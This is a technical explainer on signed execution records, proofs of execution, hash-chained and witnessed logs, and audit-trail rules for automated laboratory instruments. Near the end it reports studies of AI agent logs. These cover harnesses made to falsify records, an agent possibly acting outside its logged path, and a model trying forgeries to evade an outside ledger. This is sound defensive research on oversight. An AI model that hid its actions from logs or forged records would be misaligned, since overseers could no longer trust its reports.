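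NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter with the certificate number, stating that the product is or contains a validated module and that this module provides all the product's cryptographic services. A laboratory buying an instrument needs to ask several further questions:

- Which hardware and firmware versions will be in the delivered instrument, and do they match the certificate?
- What is the module's level for physical security, and does it protect against measurements of its emissions?
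- Does the module generate the record-signing key itself, or does the factory load it?
- Does the instrument sign in approved mode, and how can an operator see this?
- Which program writes the text of the record, where does it run, and can other software ask the module for a signature?
- When a flaw appears, will the vendor release a repair before it has a new certificate?
- Can the vendor replace the module when its certificate expires or its signature algorithm becomes unsafe, and who pays?

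The laboratory can check the versions and levels against NIST's database and the security policy. For most of the other answers it has to rely on the vendor, so those answers belong in the purchase contract. NIST does not assess a module's supply chain or the supplier's ownership, so a laboratory worried about a compromised vendor has to investigate them separately.

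## Signing a record of each step after it has run

The controller can give even a certified chip in LH-0417 useless text to sign. What a customer can learn from the signature depends on what the controller writes in the execution record and where it gets its numbers.

### The fields of an execution record

For step 1 of the dye run, a useful record might contain the following (the values are invented):

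| Field | Record for step 1 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | LH-0417 | A record from another liquid handler can stand in for a missing one |
| Plan hash | 9b4e… | A record of the same transfer from last week's plan also matches |
| Step | 1 | One record can pass for two similar steps |
| Parameters received | A1 to B1, 50,000 nL | Nobody can tell a wrong command from a faulty instrument |
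| Values measured | 500 motor steps, counted by an encoder | The record only repeats the command |
| Start and end time | 10:14:03 to 10:14:09 | The dye may have arrived after the mixing |
| Firmware and calibration in force | Version 4.2, 0.1 µL per step | A changed calibration constant leaves no trace |
| Counter | 1041 | Someone can remove the record without leaving a gap |
| Latest boot report | Hash c07a… | Nobody can tell what software wrote the record |
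| Signature | Covers every field above | Anyone can write or edit the record |

An encoder is a sensor that measures how far a motor's shaft has turned. It can show that the motor stalled, which a count of the commands sent to the motor cannot.

The counter needs storage that survives a power cut and that software cannot wind back, such as a counter in a TPM. If LH-0417 kept the number in an ordinary file, an operator could restore the old file after a failed transfer and record the second attempt as 1041 too. With a protected counter, a jump from 1040 to 1042 shows that a record is missing. The gap may be innocent, because the power can fail after the counter goes up but before the chip signs the record. A signed note at each restart would help an auditor recognise such cases. The counter does not show that someone has deleted the newest records, which is one reason to link records in a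 hash chain.

The reference to the boot report also helps date the record. Suppose the verifier requests a boot report at 09:55 and sends a nonce with the request. Nobody can compute the hash of that report before it exists, so if a record contains the hash, the controller must have signed it after 09:55. The record's start and end times are weaker evidence, since an operator may be able to change the instrument's clock.

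### Accepted, completed and measured

"Transfer successful" in a log can mean several things. The instrument may only have accepted the command and put it in its queue. It may have completed the command, for example by moving a motor to its target position. Or a sensor may have measured the effect and found about 50 µL of new liquid in B1.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an event ledger that makes part of this distinction. An instrument answers a command with "accepted", "completed" or "failed". "Completed" means that the command has met a condition chosen by the interface's designer. For a heater, the condition might be that the temperature has been stable for a set time. For a pump, it might be only that the motor has stopped, which can be true even if the pump delivered 40 µL instead of 50 µL.

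The ledger has no separate state for a measured effect. The closest equivalent is the result of a separate "Read" command, which must include units, the sampling time, a quality flag and the version of the calibration. Zhang and colleagues also define a mass-transfer error for comparing systems:

Δm = |target mass − measured mass|

For the 40 µL transfer, a balance under the plate would show a gain of about 40 mg, because a microlitre of dilute dye weighs about a milligram. That is about 10 mg below the 50 mg target, although the command's status is still "completed". Zhang and colleagues also warn that a pump can be consistently wrong. If it delivers 40 µL to every well, the wells all match each other, so the laboratory has to compare them with the target to detect the error.

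The ledger records six types of event: the agent's proposal, the safety check, the dispatch to the instrument, the acknowledgement, the completion and any compensating action. Each entry lists the events that led to it, so an auditor can trace a completed transfer back to the proposal. This helps the auditor tell a bad choice by the agent from a fault in the pump.

It also helps when a reply goes missing. Suppose the pump delivers the dye but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the orchestrator. If the orchestrator resends the command, B1 gets 100 µL. Zhang and colleagues give each command an identifier so that the system can detect a repeat. They also require a label on irreversible operations so that the software can block automatic retries.

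Instruments' clocks may disagree too. If the plate reader's clock is 90 seconds slow, its record may seem to place the reading of B1 before the dye arrived. The controlling software therefore keeps a clock that never runs backwards, and the ledger stores that clock's time, the instrument's own time and the difference between the two clocks. The order in which reports arrive is not enough to establish the order of the steps, because one instrument may report late.

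Most of this is still a proposal. The existing software stores commands, device events and the raw bytes exchanged with instruments in an ordinary database. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the database needs more protection against people with privileged access. An administrator could change "failed" to "completed" in that database, but not in a record that LH-0417 had signed.

### When the record repeats the command

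The easiest way to write an execution record is to copy the command into it. LH-0417's software might do this:

1. Read the volume from the command, 50 µL.
2. Divide it by the calibration constant and run the motor for that many steps.
3. Write "50 µL, completed", taking the volume from the command.
4. Send the text to the secure chip for signing.

Nothing that happens in line 2 can change the volume in line 3. The record will show 50 µL even if the motor stalls, and the signature will verify. A record with the encoder's count and the calibration constant is more useful:

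| What happened | Record that copies the command | Record with measured values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transfer | 50 µL | 500 steps at 0.1 µL |
| Wrong calibration constant, 40 µL delivered | 50 µL | 400 steps at 0.125 µL |
| Motor stalled halfway | 50 µL | 250 steps at 0.1 µL |
| Blocked tip, nothing delivered | 50 µL | 500 steps at 0.1 µL |

The wrong constant is easy to miss because the record's arithmetic is correct (400 × 0.125 = 50), so the verifier has to know that the approved constant is 0.1. The blocked tip looks the same as a correct transfer in both records, so detecting it requires a sensor that responds to the liquid.

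A buyer can check whether an instrument copies commanded values into its signed records by disconnecting the pump's motor and requesting a 50 µL transfer. If the instrument signs a record of a normal delivery, the numbers came from the command. This test can reveal badly designed firmware, but it is not reliable against malicious firmware, which can fabricate encoder counts as easily as volumes.

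### Proving that the measuring code ran

Malware that arrives after start-up does not appear in the boot report, and it can skip the code that reads the encoder and write "500" itself. A proof of execution addresses this by tying a result to one complete run of a particular piece of code.

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) designed a system of this type for small embedded processors in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*. They first called it VAPE and later *APEX*. They assume that an attacker may control all the ordinary software on the device. A small circuit beside the processor monitors which instruction is running and which memory addresses change.

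The verifier specifies two areas of memory. The code region holds the program that has to run, such as the function that drives the pump and reads the encoder. The output region holds its result. The circuit also controls a single bit called EXEC, which no software can write. A run goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and the addresses of the two regions.
2. Ordinary software on the device stores these values and starts the program. The circuit sets EXEC to 1 at the first instruction.
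3. The program runs to its last instruction and leaves its result in the output region.
4. A separate program in read-only memory computes the proof, using a secret key that only it can read.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the code it expected, the result it received and an EXEC value of 1.

The circuit clears EXEC if any of these things happens before the proof is complete:

- The processor leaves the code region early or enters it anywhere except at the first instruction.
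- An interrupt, a signal that makes the processor switch to other code, arrives while the program is running.
- Another component uses its direct access to memory during the run.
- Anything changes the code, the nonce or the addresses of the regions.
- Anything except the program writes to the output region.
- The device restarts.

Once the flag is 0, only a new run from the first instruction can set it again, so malware can prevent a valid proof but cannot restore one it has invalidated. Malware also cannot run the program in advance and wait for a request, because storing the new nonce clears the flag.

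The proof uses HMAC, the keyed hash that DICE also uses:

- one-time key = KDF(device's secret key, nonce)
- proof = HMAC(one-time key, code region || output region || stored values, including EXEC)

KDF is a function that derives one key from another. If malware changes the output from 400 to 500 after the run, EXEC becomes 0 and the proof no longer matches what the verifier computes.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a prototype on a reprogrammable chip, using an open-source version of the MSP430, a 16-bit processor. APEX and the attestation system beneath it added 302 lookup tables (the chip's small logic blocks) to the processor's 1,904, an increase of about 16%. They also added 44 registers (one-bit memory cells) to its 691, an increase of about 6%. APEX did not slow the program down, but computing the proof took up to about 0.9 seconds at 8 MHz when the two regions filled all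 8 kB of program memory.

The team also used automated tools to check the circuit's design against 20 formal rules, which took about three minutes on a desktop computer. The result holds only if the processor itself follows its specification.

The demonstration was a fire sensor that measured temperature and humidity and could sound a buzzer. Adapting existing software for it took about 30 extra lines of code. A proof for the temperature reading shows that the approved code read the correct input. A proof for the buzzer shows that the code switched the output on and then off, but the proof would be the same if the buzzer's wire were broken.

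A liquid handler would have the same limitation. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) explains that a proof of execution protects data from the moment it becomes digital. The proof can protect the encoder's count of 500 steps, but it can't show that those steps moved 50 µL of dye.

Malware could change the requested volume or the calibration constant in memory just before the program starts, and EXEC would still be 1. The program should therefore copy both values into the output region along with the encoder's count. An extension called DIALED automates this by logging every input the program reads from outside its own working memory.

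APEX does not protect against bugs in the approved code either. An attacker might send an input that makes the program run its own instructions in the wrong order. Another extension, Tiny-CFA, logs the destination of each jump so that the verifier can reconstruct the order.

APEX's threat model excludes physical attacks, so it offers little protection against an operator who opens the instrument and rewires the encoder. Its use of HMAC is also a problem in a dispute, because the key is symmetric, like Unitree's, and a verifier could therefore forge proofs. A signature would avoid this.

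### Running without interruption

Instruments rely heavily on interrupts. *ASAP* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2022) gives the example of a medical syringe pump. The pump's processor starts the injection, sets a timer and sleeps until the timer's interrupt wakes it to stop the injection. With APEX, that interrupt would clear EXEC and invalidate the proof.

The pump could instead stay awake and count down, but this wastes battery power. More seriously, the processor could not respond if the patient pressed "cancel" during the injection. A liquid handler's controller may similarly use a timer to space the motor's steps, and it should respond at once when the arm hits a limit switch. Allowing every interrupt would be unsafe, because malware could use one to change the timer or the stored volume halfway through the transfer.

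ASAP permits only selected interrupts. The developer puts the code that handles them inside the code region, where the proof covers it. When an approved interrupt arrives, the processor stays inside that region and EXEC remains 1. Any other interrupt takes the processor outside the region and sets EXEC to 0. ASAP also protects the interrupt table and includes it in the proof, because the table lists the address of the code for each interrupt. Otherwise malware could redirect a timer interrupt into the middle of the pump program.

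Caulfield and colleagues tested this with a simple loop and a handler for an external signal such as a button press. In simulation, the approved interrupt left the flag at 1 and an unapproved one cleared it. ASAP needed slightly less hardware than APEX (24 fewer lookup tables and three fewer registers) because its circuit did not have to monitor the interrupt signal.

An ASAP proof can be valid even if the transfer is incomplete. If someone presses "stop" after 20 µL and the stop handler is part of the approved code, EXEC stays at 1. The program must write the reason for stopping and the final encoder count into the output region, or the verifier may mistake the aborted transfer for a complete one.

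A laboratory cannot add either design to an instrument it already owns. The circuit needs signals from inside the processor, such as the address of the current instruction, that ordinary chips do not expose. A chip maker would have to include the circuit in a new processor, and an instrument maker would then have to build a controller around it. Both designs are also meant for small processors with one core, about 64 kB of addressable memory and no operating system. The board that drives a single pump might be simple enough, but a controller that runs Linux and coordinates the whole liquid handler would not be.

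A vendor could get some of the same protection with existing parts by giving the encoder its own small processor and signing key. If nobody can change that processor's software after manufacture, malware on the main controller cannot alter the count before it is signed. However, the vendor could not fix a bug in that software without replacing the part.

### Signed results in the Lab Agent Protocol

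The Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), whose approval tokens cover commands before they run, also defines a signed result for completed measurements. The result needs no new processor because LAP's instrument agent, which produces it, is software. Zhu and colleagues require the result to include units, a reference to the calibration, a statement of uncertainty and details of how the instrument made the measurement. These include the parameters and their hash, the start and end times, the firmware version, the room conditions and any approval token.

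In their example, an X-ray instrument scans a powder for almost 20 minutes. The result includes a few readings and the hash of a separate raw data file, so that later changes to the file can be detected. The instrument agent must also reject a task if the calibration has expired. In step 4 of the dye run, this rule would stop a plate reader with an overdue calibration, but not one with a recent, incorrect calibration.

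LAP's result covers most of the fields that an execution record needs. However, the example has no counter, so a laboratory could leave out an embarrassing result without creating a gap in the numbering. It also has no reference to a boot report, so a customer could not tell what software had produced the other results. The parameter hash covers only one command, so the laboratory would have to add a hash of the whole approved plan and the step number.

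It is less clear who signs the result. Zhu and colleagues refer once to an "instrument signature", but in their security section and full example, the laboratory's authority signs. If the laboratory holds that key on a server, the signature shows that the laboratory vouches for the result, but not that a particular plate reader made the measurement. A dishonest laboratory could sign invented readings.

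Zhu and colleagues concede that the protocol cannot stop a compromised instrument agent from giving false information about the instrument or ignoring a safety check, since no rule about messages could. They therefore treat physical interlocks as the last line of defence. For example, a door switch wired directly to an X-ray source can cut the power whatever the software does. Such an interlock protects people even when the record is false, but it does not correct the record.

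### Where to put the signer

A signature is most useful when the signer had direct access to the facts in the record. In step 1 of the dye run, each possible signer has access to different facts:

| Signer | What it can honestly vouch for | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | It sent a 50 µL transfer under this plan | What the instrument received |
| Instrument PC | It translated the transfer into these low-level commands and received this reply | Whether the reply is true |
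| Controller | It received these commands, and the encoder counted 500 steps | Whether any liquid moved |
| Sensor with its own key | The plate gained 50 mg between 10:14:03 and 10:14:09 | Which command caused the gain, and whether the liquid was dye |

If a laboratory can equip only one computer to sign records, the controller is usually the best choice because it is the last computer before the pump and has both the command and the encoder's count. An orchestrator is much easier to equip with a key, but it should sign only what it sent, since a record such as "50 µL delivered" would rely on a report from another computer.

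If the controller records only positions, the instrument PC could translate them into well names and sign the result, but malware on the PC could then swap two wells. It is better to include a map from positions to wells in the approved plan, so that the verifier can convert the controller's signed positions into well names without relying on the PC. Someone still has to check that the right plate is in that position.

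Signatures from several places help locate a fault. Suppose the orchestrator signs that it sent a command for 50 µL and the controller signs that it received one for 40 µL. Either the orchestrator's record is false or something changed the command on the way, so the instrument PC is an obvious place to look. If both recorded 50 µL but the balance reading rose by only 40 mg, the pump, its calibration and the balance are more likely causes.

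The sensor needs its own key for this to work. If the balance sends unsigned readings to the controller, malware on the controller can change 40 mg to 50 mg before signing the record. The laboratory should also keep the sensor outside the instrument's control, since a controller that can recalibrate the balance can make it sign the wrong weight.

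## Chaining the records so that changes and gaps show

A verifier can check each of LH-0417's signed records separately, but a valid signature on one record gives no information about the others. An operator who dislikes a record can delete it and hand over the rest, and every remaining signature will verify. A hash chain makes such changes visible, because the hash stored with each record depends on all the records before it:

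h(i) = H(h(i−1) || record i)

A TPM uses the same rule to update its start-up registers, but applies it to programs instead of records. The starting value h(0) is fixed, often at zero. The latest hash, called the log head, commits to everything in the log so far.

Suppose the pump delivers only 120 µL of water in step 2 of the dye run, and the four records enter the log. The toy rule from the start-up example can stand in for SHA-256. It multiplies the old hash by 10, adds the number in the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

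| Step | Number in the record | Hash in the log | Number after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dye, µL | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2. Water, µL | 120 | 38 | 150 | 68 |
| 3. Mixing cycles | 5 | 94 | 5 | 6 |
| 4. Wavelength, nm | 520 | 5 | 520 | 95 |

The operator later changes 120 to 150. If the operator leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 68 at step 2, where the log has 38. If the operator replaces 38 with 68, the mismatch moves to step 3, because 68 leads to 6 and the log has 94. To remove every mismatch, the operator has to rewrite all the later hashes, which changes the log head from 5 to 95, and anyone who kept a copy of the old head will notice.

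The idea comes from Haber and Stornetta's *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991), which proposed linking each time-stamp to earlier ones so that no one could feasibly backdate a document, even with the time-stamping service's help. The service also never saw the documents, which matters to a laboratory that has to prove the date of an experiment without revealing the experiment itself.

### What the owner of a chain can still do

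If only the laboratory holds the chain, it can alter a record and recompute every later hash, so the chain gives outsiders little protection.

| Weakness | Example from the dye run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | The operator changes 120 to 150 and recalculates every later hash | The controller signs each record together with the previous hash |
| Forging with a stolen key | A thief signs a new record for step 2 | The controller replaces its key after each record and erases the old one |
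| Truncation | The operator deletes steps 3 and 4 | A signed counter reading, or a log head stored elsewhere |
| Forking | The customer sees 150 µL and the auditor sees 120 µL | Outsiders compare log heads and ask for proofs that they are consistent |
| Omission | Someone adds dye to B1 without making a record | A second record that another party writes |

Signatures stop the operator from changing a record and recomputing the hashes to hide it. If the controller signs each record together with the previous record's hash, the operator cannot change 120 to 150, or remove step 2 and join its neighbours, without invalidating a signature. The jump in the device counter is a simpler sign that step 2 is missing.

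Neither method detects records missing from the end of the log. If the four records have numbers 1041 to 1044 and the operator deletes the last two, the log looks the same as one from a run that stopped at 1042. While the instrument is still available, the verifier can send it a nonce and ask for a signed reading of the counter. A reading of 1044 shows that two records are missing. This check is impossible once the laboratory has sold or scrapped the instrument, so the verifier also needs evidence stored at the time.

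### Replacing and erasing keys

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed the case where an attacker captures the machine that keeps the log, including its current key. Their method protects the entries made before the capture. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), explain how it works. Applied to the dye run, it would go as follows:

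1. The controller and a trusted server agree on a secret key A₁.
2. After step 1, the controller uses A₁ to compute a keyed hash of h(1), and stores it as a tag with the record.
3. It computes the next key, A₂ = F(A₁), where F is a function that nobody can practically run backwards.
4. It erases A₁, and uses A₂ for step 2.

An attacker who breaks in during step 3 finds A₃ and can forge every record from then on. But the attacker cannot compute A₂ from A₃, and so cannot make a correct tag for an altered step 2. The server has A₁, so it can compute the later keys and check the tags. The old keys must actually be erased, which takes some care with flash memory because it can keep old copies of overwritten data.

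Ma and Tsudik found two gaps in this method. First, the thief can truncate the log by deleting the newest entries, and the server will accept the shorter log because it has no record of how many entries there should be. The second gap arises when an auditor reads the log at the instrument and sends the server only the last hash and tag. The thief can change step 2, recompute the hashes and use the stolen key to make a valid tag for the last entry. The server confirms that last tag, and detects the bad tag on step 2 only when someone sends it the whole log. An auditor should therefore have every tag checked.

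Their own method merges the signatures on all records into one and erases the separate ones. If someone deletes any record, even the last, the combined signature no longer verifies, and an attacker cannot extract a valid signature for a shorter log from it. They assume that the machine behaves correctly until an attacker takes it over, which may not hold in a laboratory whose operator is a suspect. Such an operator could copy the log and its combined signature at 10:00, restore the copy at 11:00, and present a shorter log that still verifies.

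Ma and Tsudik describe one version with shared keys and another with public-key signatures. The signature version suits a dispute better, because shared keys would let the server forge tags.

### Sending log heads to a witness

A witness is an independent party that keeps copies of the laboratory's log heads. It might be a customer, a university library or a commercial time-stamping service. Every ten minutes, the laboratory sends its latest head to the witness, which stores it with the time of arrival and returns a signed receipt. The head is a 32-byte hash, so the witness learns nothing about the experiments from it.

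A laboratory that makes 10,000 records a day and sends a head every ten minutes makes about 69 records between heads. Until the next head is sent off-site, someone with the signing key can replace all of those records, while an operator without the key can only delete the newest of them. Sending a head every minute reduces the number of exposed records to about seven. At 32 bytes for each hash and 64 for its signature, a year of heads takes up about 5 MB at ten-minute intervals and 50 MB at one-minute intervals, so storage is no reason to choose the longer interval.

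Stored heads also expose backdated forgeries made with a stolen key, because a false record dated 20 September will not be covered by any head that the witness received in September. The same check works if someone later recovers the key with a quantum computer, as long as the witness still has its copies and SHA-256 remains secure.

A dishonest laboratory could instead keep two logs. In the toy example, it would show the auditor the log that ends in 5 and the customer the one that ends in 95, and each log would pass when checked alone. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), treat the log's owner as completely untrusted for this reason. Their design needs at least one honest auditor. Everyone who submits an entry receives a signed head and immediately passes it on to auditors, who compare the heads they receive. Alternatively, the owner can publish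 each head where all the auditors will see the same one.

Crosby and Wallach also point out that an owner who knows nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught. A laboratory that pays a witness to store heads gains very little if nobody ever compares the log with those heads.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Checking a record against a later head is slow with a plain chain, because the checker has to follow every link in between. At 10,000 records a day, a year's log has 3.65 million entries. If the chain links 32-byte hashes of the records, a proof for a randomly chosen record averages about 58 MB.

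A Merkle tree hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until one hash is left at the top. For the four dye records:

- a = H(record 1), b = H(record 2), c = H(record 3), d = H(record 4)
- left = H(a || b), right = H(c || d)
- root = H(left || right)

The root serves as the log head. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the laboratory supplies the record with two other hashes, a and right. The customer computes b from the record, then H(a || b), then the root, and compares the result with the head that the witness stored. Records 1, 3 and 4 stay private. This is an inclusion proof, and for n records it needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a year's records:

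- log₂ 3,650,000 ≈ 21.8, so 22 hashes
- 22 × 32 bytes = 704 bytes

Crosby and Wallach measured a similar saving. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype returned a 3 KB proof, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

A consistency proof shows that the log under a new head still contains every record under the old head, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the witness has the root for the four dye records, and the laboratory then adds records 5 to 8. The new root is H(old root || root of records 5 to 8), so the laboratory supplies the second of these hashes and the witness recomputes the new root. If someone has changed the record of step 2 in the meantime, the root of the altered log will not match the witness's result, and the laboratory cannot produce a valid proof. Other log sizes usually require more hashes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the log's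 size.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) had already used trees to make time-stamping more efficient. The best-known application is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) traces its trees to Crosby and Wallach. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes how such logs work now. The log's operator signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the root. A witness adds its own signature only if the checkpoint is consistent with every earlier one it has seen, so the operator can't keep two versions of the log unless the witnesses cooperate. Before hashing, the log also puts one byte in front of records and a different byte in front of pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

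Laboratory records need random data added before hashing, because their contents are easy to guess. A customer who receives an inclusion proof also receives the hash of a neighbouring record, which may belong to a competitor. If that record contains only a volume and two well names, the customer can hash all the likely combinations until one matches. In Ghosh's protocol, where AI agents send each other claims backed by log entries, the log combines the private values with 32 random bytes before hashing, which makes guessing infeasible.

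Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. It accepted ten of the lies, and all ten cited an event that had happened but was later undone, such as a software test that passed but then failed after someone changed the code. A laboratory could mislead a customer in the same way. If it reads B1 twice and gets 0.50 and then 0.70, it can supply a valid inclusion proof for the first reading and leave out the second. The customer should ask for every record of the run, with consecutive counter numbers.

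### Clocks, outages and several instruments

An operator can set an instrument's clock to any time. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta give two principles for dating a document without trusting its author's clock. To show that the document was written after a given moment, the author has to include something nobody could have predicted before then. In an execution record, this can be the hash of a fresh boot report. To show that the document was written before a given moment, the author has to cause an event, based on the document, that others can observe.

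A witness can provide both. Suppose it returns a signed receipt at 10:10, and the controller includes the receipt's hash in the record for step 1. The next log head, which covers that record, reaches the witness at 10:20. The controller must have signed the record between 10:10 and 10:20 by the witness's clock, even if its own clock is an hour slow. The pump may have moved earlier, since the controller can delay signing.

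Network outages give attackers more time to tamper with records. Ma and Tsudik note that when a remote log server is unreachable, entries wait on the local machine, where an attacker who has the machine's current key can alter them. At 10,000 records a day, a six-hour outage leaves 2,500 records waiting. A dishonest operator can cause an outage by unplugging a cable. When the connection returns, the laboratory should prove that its new head is consistent with the last one before the outage, and the verifier should mark the records in between as weakly dated. For irreversible steps, the orchestrator could wait until the witness is reachable again.

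It helps to send heads on a fixed schedule even when no instrument is running, because a missing head then shows that something is wrong. Ma and Tsudik object that forcing a log to make regular entries wastes computing power and storage. Their objection is fair for a small medical implant, but a laboratory can easily handle 144 short messages a day.

A witness can fail too, so a laboratory might use four and require signatures from any three, which lets work continue if one is offline. Two conflicting heads would each need three of the four signatures, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both. One dishonest witness alone therefore could not help the laboratory fork its log.

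When several instruments write to a single chain, it can split by accident. If the liquid handler and the plate reader both read the same head at 10:14 and each add a record to it, two records follow the same head. A central log program can prevent this by putting incoming records in order. Its capacity is unlikely to be a problem, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,000 records a day is about one every nine seconds.

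The other solution is to give each instrument its own chain and enter the heads of those chains in a shared tree. An outage at the plate reader then does not hold up the liquid handler, but the order of steps on different instruments becomes harder to prove. That order matters in the dye run, where the reader must measure B1 after the mixing. The plate reader can include the hash of the liquid handler's step 3 record in its own record for step 4. Because that hash could not be computed before the step 3 record existed, it shows that the step 4 record was made later. This arrangement is probably better for most laboratories, because each controller keeps control of its own chain and counter.

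### Actions that nobody recorded

All these methods protect records that already exist. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues formally that they cannot show that a log is complete. In Zhao's model, the audited party writes and signs its own log and may omit actions but never invents them. Independent parties, such as a mail server that every message passes through, accurately record what reaches them. An auditor can find that a claim about all the actions is supported, contradicted or undecidable.

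Take the claim that every addition of liquid to B1 was in the approved plan. The argument then has four steps:

1. Imagine a day on which the claim is true.
2. Imagine a second day that is identical, except that someone also adds 50 µL of dye by a route that produces no record.
3. The signed entries, the hash chain and the witness's heads are the same on both days.
4. An auditor who sees the same evidence must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second day and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, which leaves "undecidable".

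Better cryptography does not affect the third step. The argument fails only if an independent record would have differed on the second day, for instance because a balance under the plate logs every gain in weight.

Contradicting such a claim takes much less evidence. One authenticated transfer with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals is enough, even if half the other records are missing.

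Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented case. An AI agent's valid, signed, hash-chained log contains three emails with attachments, but the mail server shows that four left the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server's record does not show who sent it. A laboratory would have the same problem if its balance showed an addition that no other instrument had recorded, since a person with a hand pipette could have made it.

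Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same limit in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, then made it falsify that record in 28 runs. A harness is the software that runs an AI agent, calls tools for it and records what happened. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the AI model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A ledger kept outside the harness, which logged the traffic with the model and the programs that ran, exposed the falsification every time.

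This was the easiest of their tests, because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before any records existed, then altered 66 records from runs with a different company's model. The comparison flagged 64 of the altered records and none of the 84 unaltered ones. On an earlier set, the rules named in advance had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model. After the team extended its list of exceptions, only one was still flagged.

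Careful reading was a poor substitute for checking against a second record. When Dai and colleagues asked an AI model whether records had been altered, it suspected 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, suspected 37% and 10%.

Omissions also occurred without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, the records of 19 were missing tool calls, for this reason or one other, and nothing in those records showed a gap. If an orchestrator handled a rejected pipetting command this way, its records would not show that the agent had asked for it.

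Dai and colleagues also surveyed 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had an append-only log written by the same software. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16, but no people checked the judgements on this question. The detection rates may not carry over to laboratories, because all the runs were programming tasks of up to seven minutes. The hash chain result should carry over, because it follows from how a chain works.

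In one experiment, a rewritten test result reached both the model and the record. The ledger's message log contained the same false result. Only the log of the programs that ran exposed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to rewrite. By analogy, a log of the traffic between the orchestrator and the instruments can catch an orchestrator that alters its own log, but not a controller that reports a false volume.

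### What a device counter adds

A protected counter gives each record a number, so if a laboratory discards an embarrassing record before it reaches the log, a number will be missing. Without the counter, the chain would show no gap. The counter also prevents anyone from using a record twice. Dai and colleagues encountered this kind of reuse when they had an AI model try to defeat their comparison. All 35 of its forgeries that reused a genuine sentence passed until the team required each entry in the ledger to match only one entry in the record.

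The counter advances only when the controller signs a record, so an unsigned action leaves no gap in the numbering. Suppose a technician puts LH-0417 into a maintenance mode that makes no records, adds another 50 µL of dye to B1, and returns the machine to normal operation. The records before and after this are numbered 1041 and 1042. The signatures, chain, counter and witness's heads all pass verification, but B1 contains twice as much dye as the log shows. Firmware that advanced the counter before every pump movement, including in maintenance mode, would leave a gap here. Modified firmware could skip that step, so detecting unrecorded work depends on physical traces, such as a low level in A1.

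Logging each command before it runs has the opposite weakness. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) check and sign each request that an AI model makes to a software tool, then enter the accepted requests in a Merkle tree. In a laboratory, such a log would show that an accepted 50 µL transfer has no execution record. The instrument's own log cannot show this if the controller never signed a record. The request log would not include the technician's extra dye, because the technician added it without a request. Jamshidi and colleagues exclude insiders and compromised software from their analysis, so a laboratory worried about its own staff would need additional safeguards.

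### Audit trails in drug regulation

Laboratories that make or test medicines already have to keep audit trails. In the United States, section 11.10(e) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trails that independently record operators' entries and actions (eCFR). The full clause, reproduced in AVEVA's *Audit trail* (2025), covers actions that create, modify or delete electronic records. A change must not obscure earlier information, and the laboratory must keep the trail at least as long as the records and make it available to the regulator.

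The clause mentions no hashes, signed heads or outside witnesses. An inspector may accept a database table controlled by the laboratory's own administrator if access rules and procedures protect it well enough. A hash chain could still help meet a neighbouring requirement in the eCFR, that the laboratory's validated systems be able to "discern invalid or altered records".

The rule is also about changes to records, while execution records describe what equipment did. If someone edits 120 µL to 150 µL in the laboratory's database, the audit trail should show the old value, the new value, the time and the person. If the pump moves in a mode that creates no record, there may be no entry for the rule to cover. Unlike a hash chain, the audit trail identifies the person who made a change. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, Buta considers the clause, in force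 since 1997, one of the most under-implemented requirements for computer systems in the drug industry. Many teams log only who changed what and when.

The European counterpart is Annex 11 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. Its last revision took effect in 2011, according to Clinical Pathways' *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025), and left manufacturers to decide from a risk assessment whether a system needed an audit trail. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reports that the EU and an international group of inspectorates published a new draft on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October. QbD Group's consultancy article *Eudralex Annex 11 Revision* gives summer 2026 as the expected date of the final version, so a manufacturer needs to check which text applied on the date of each run.

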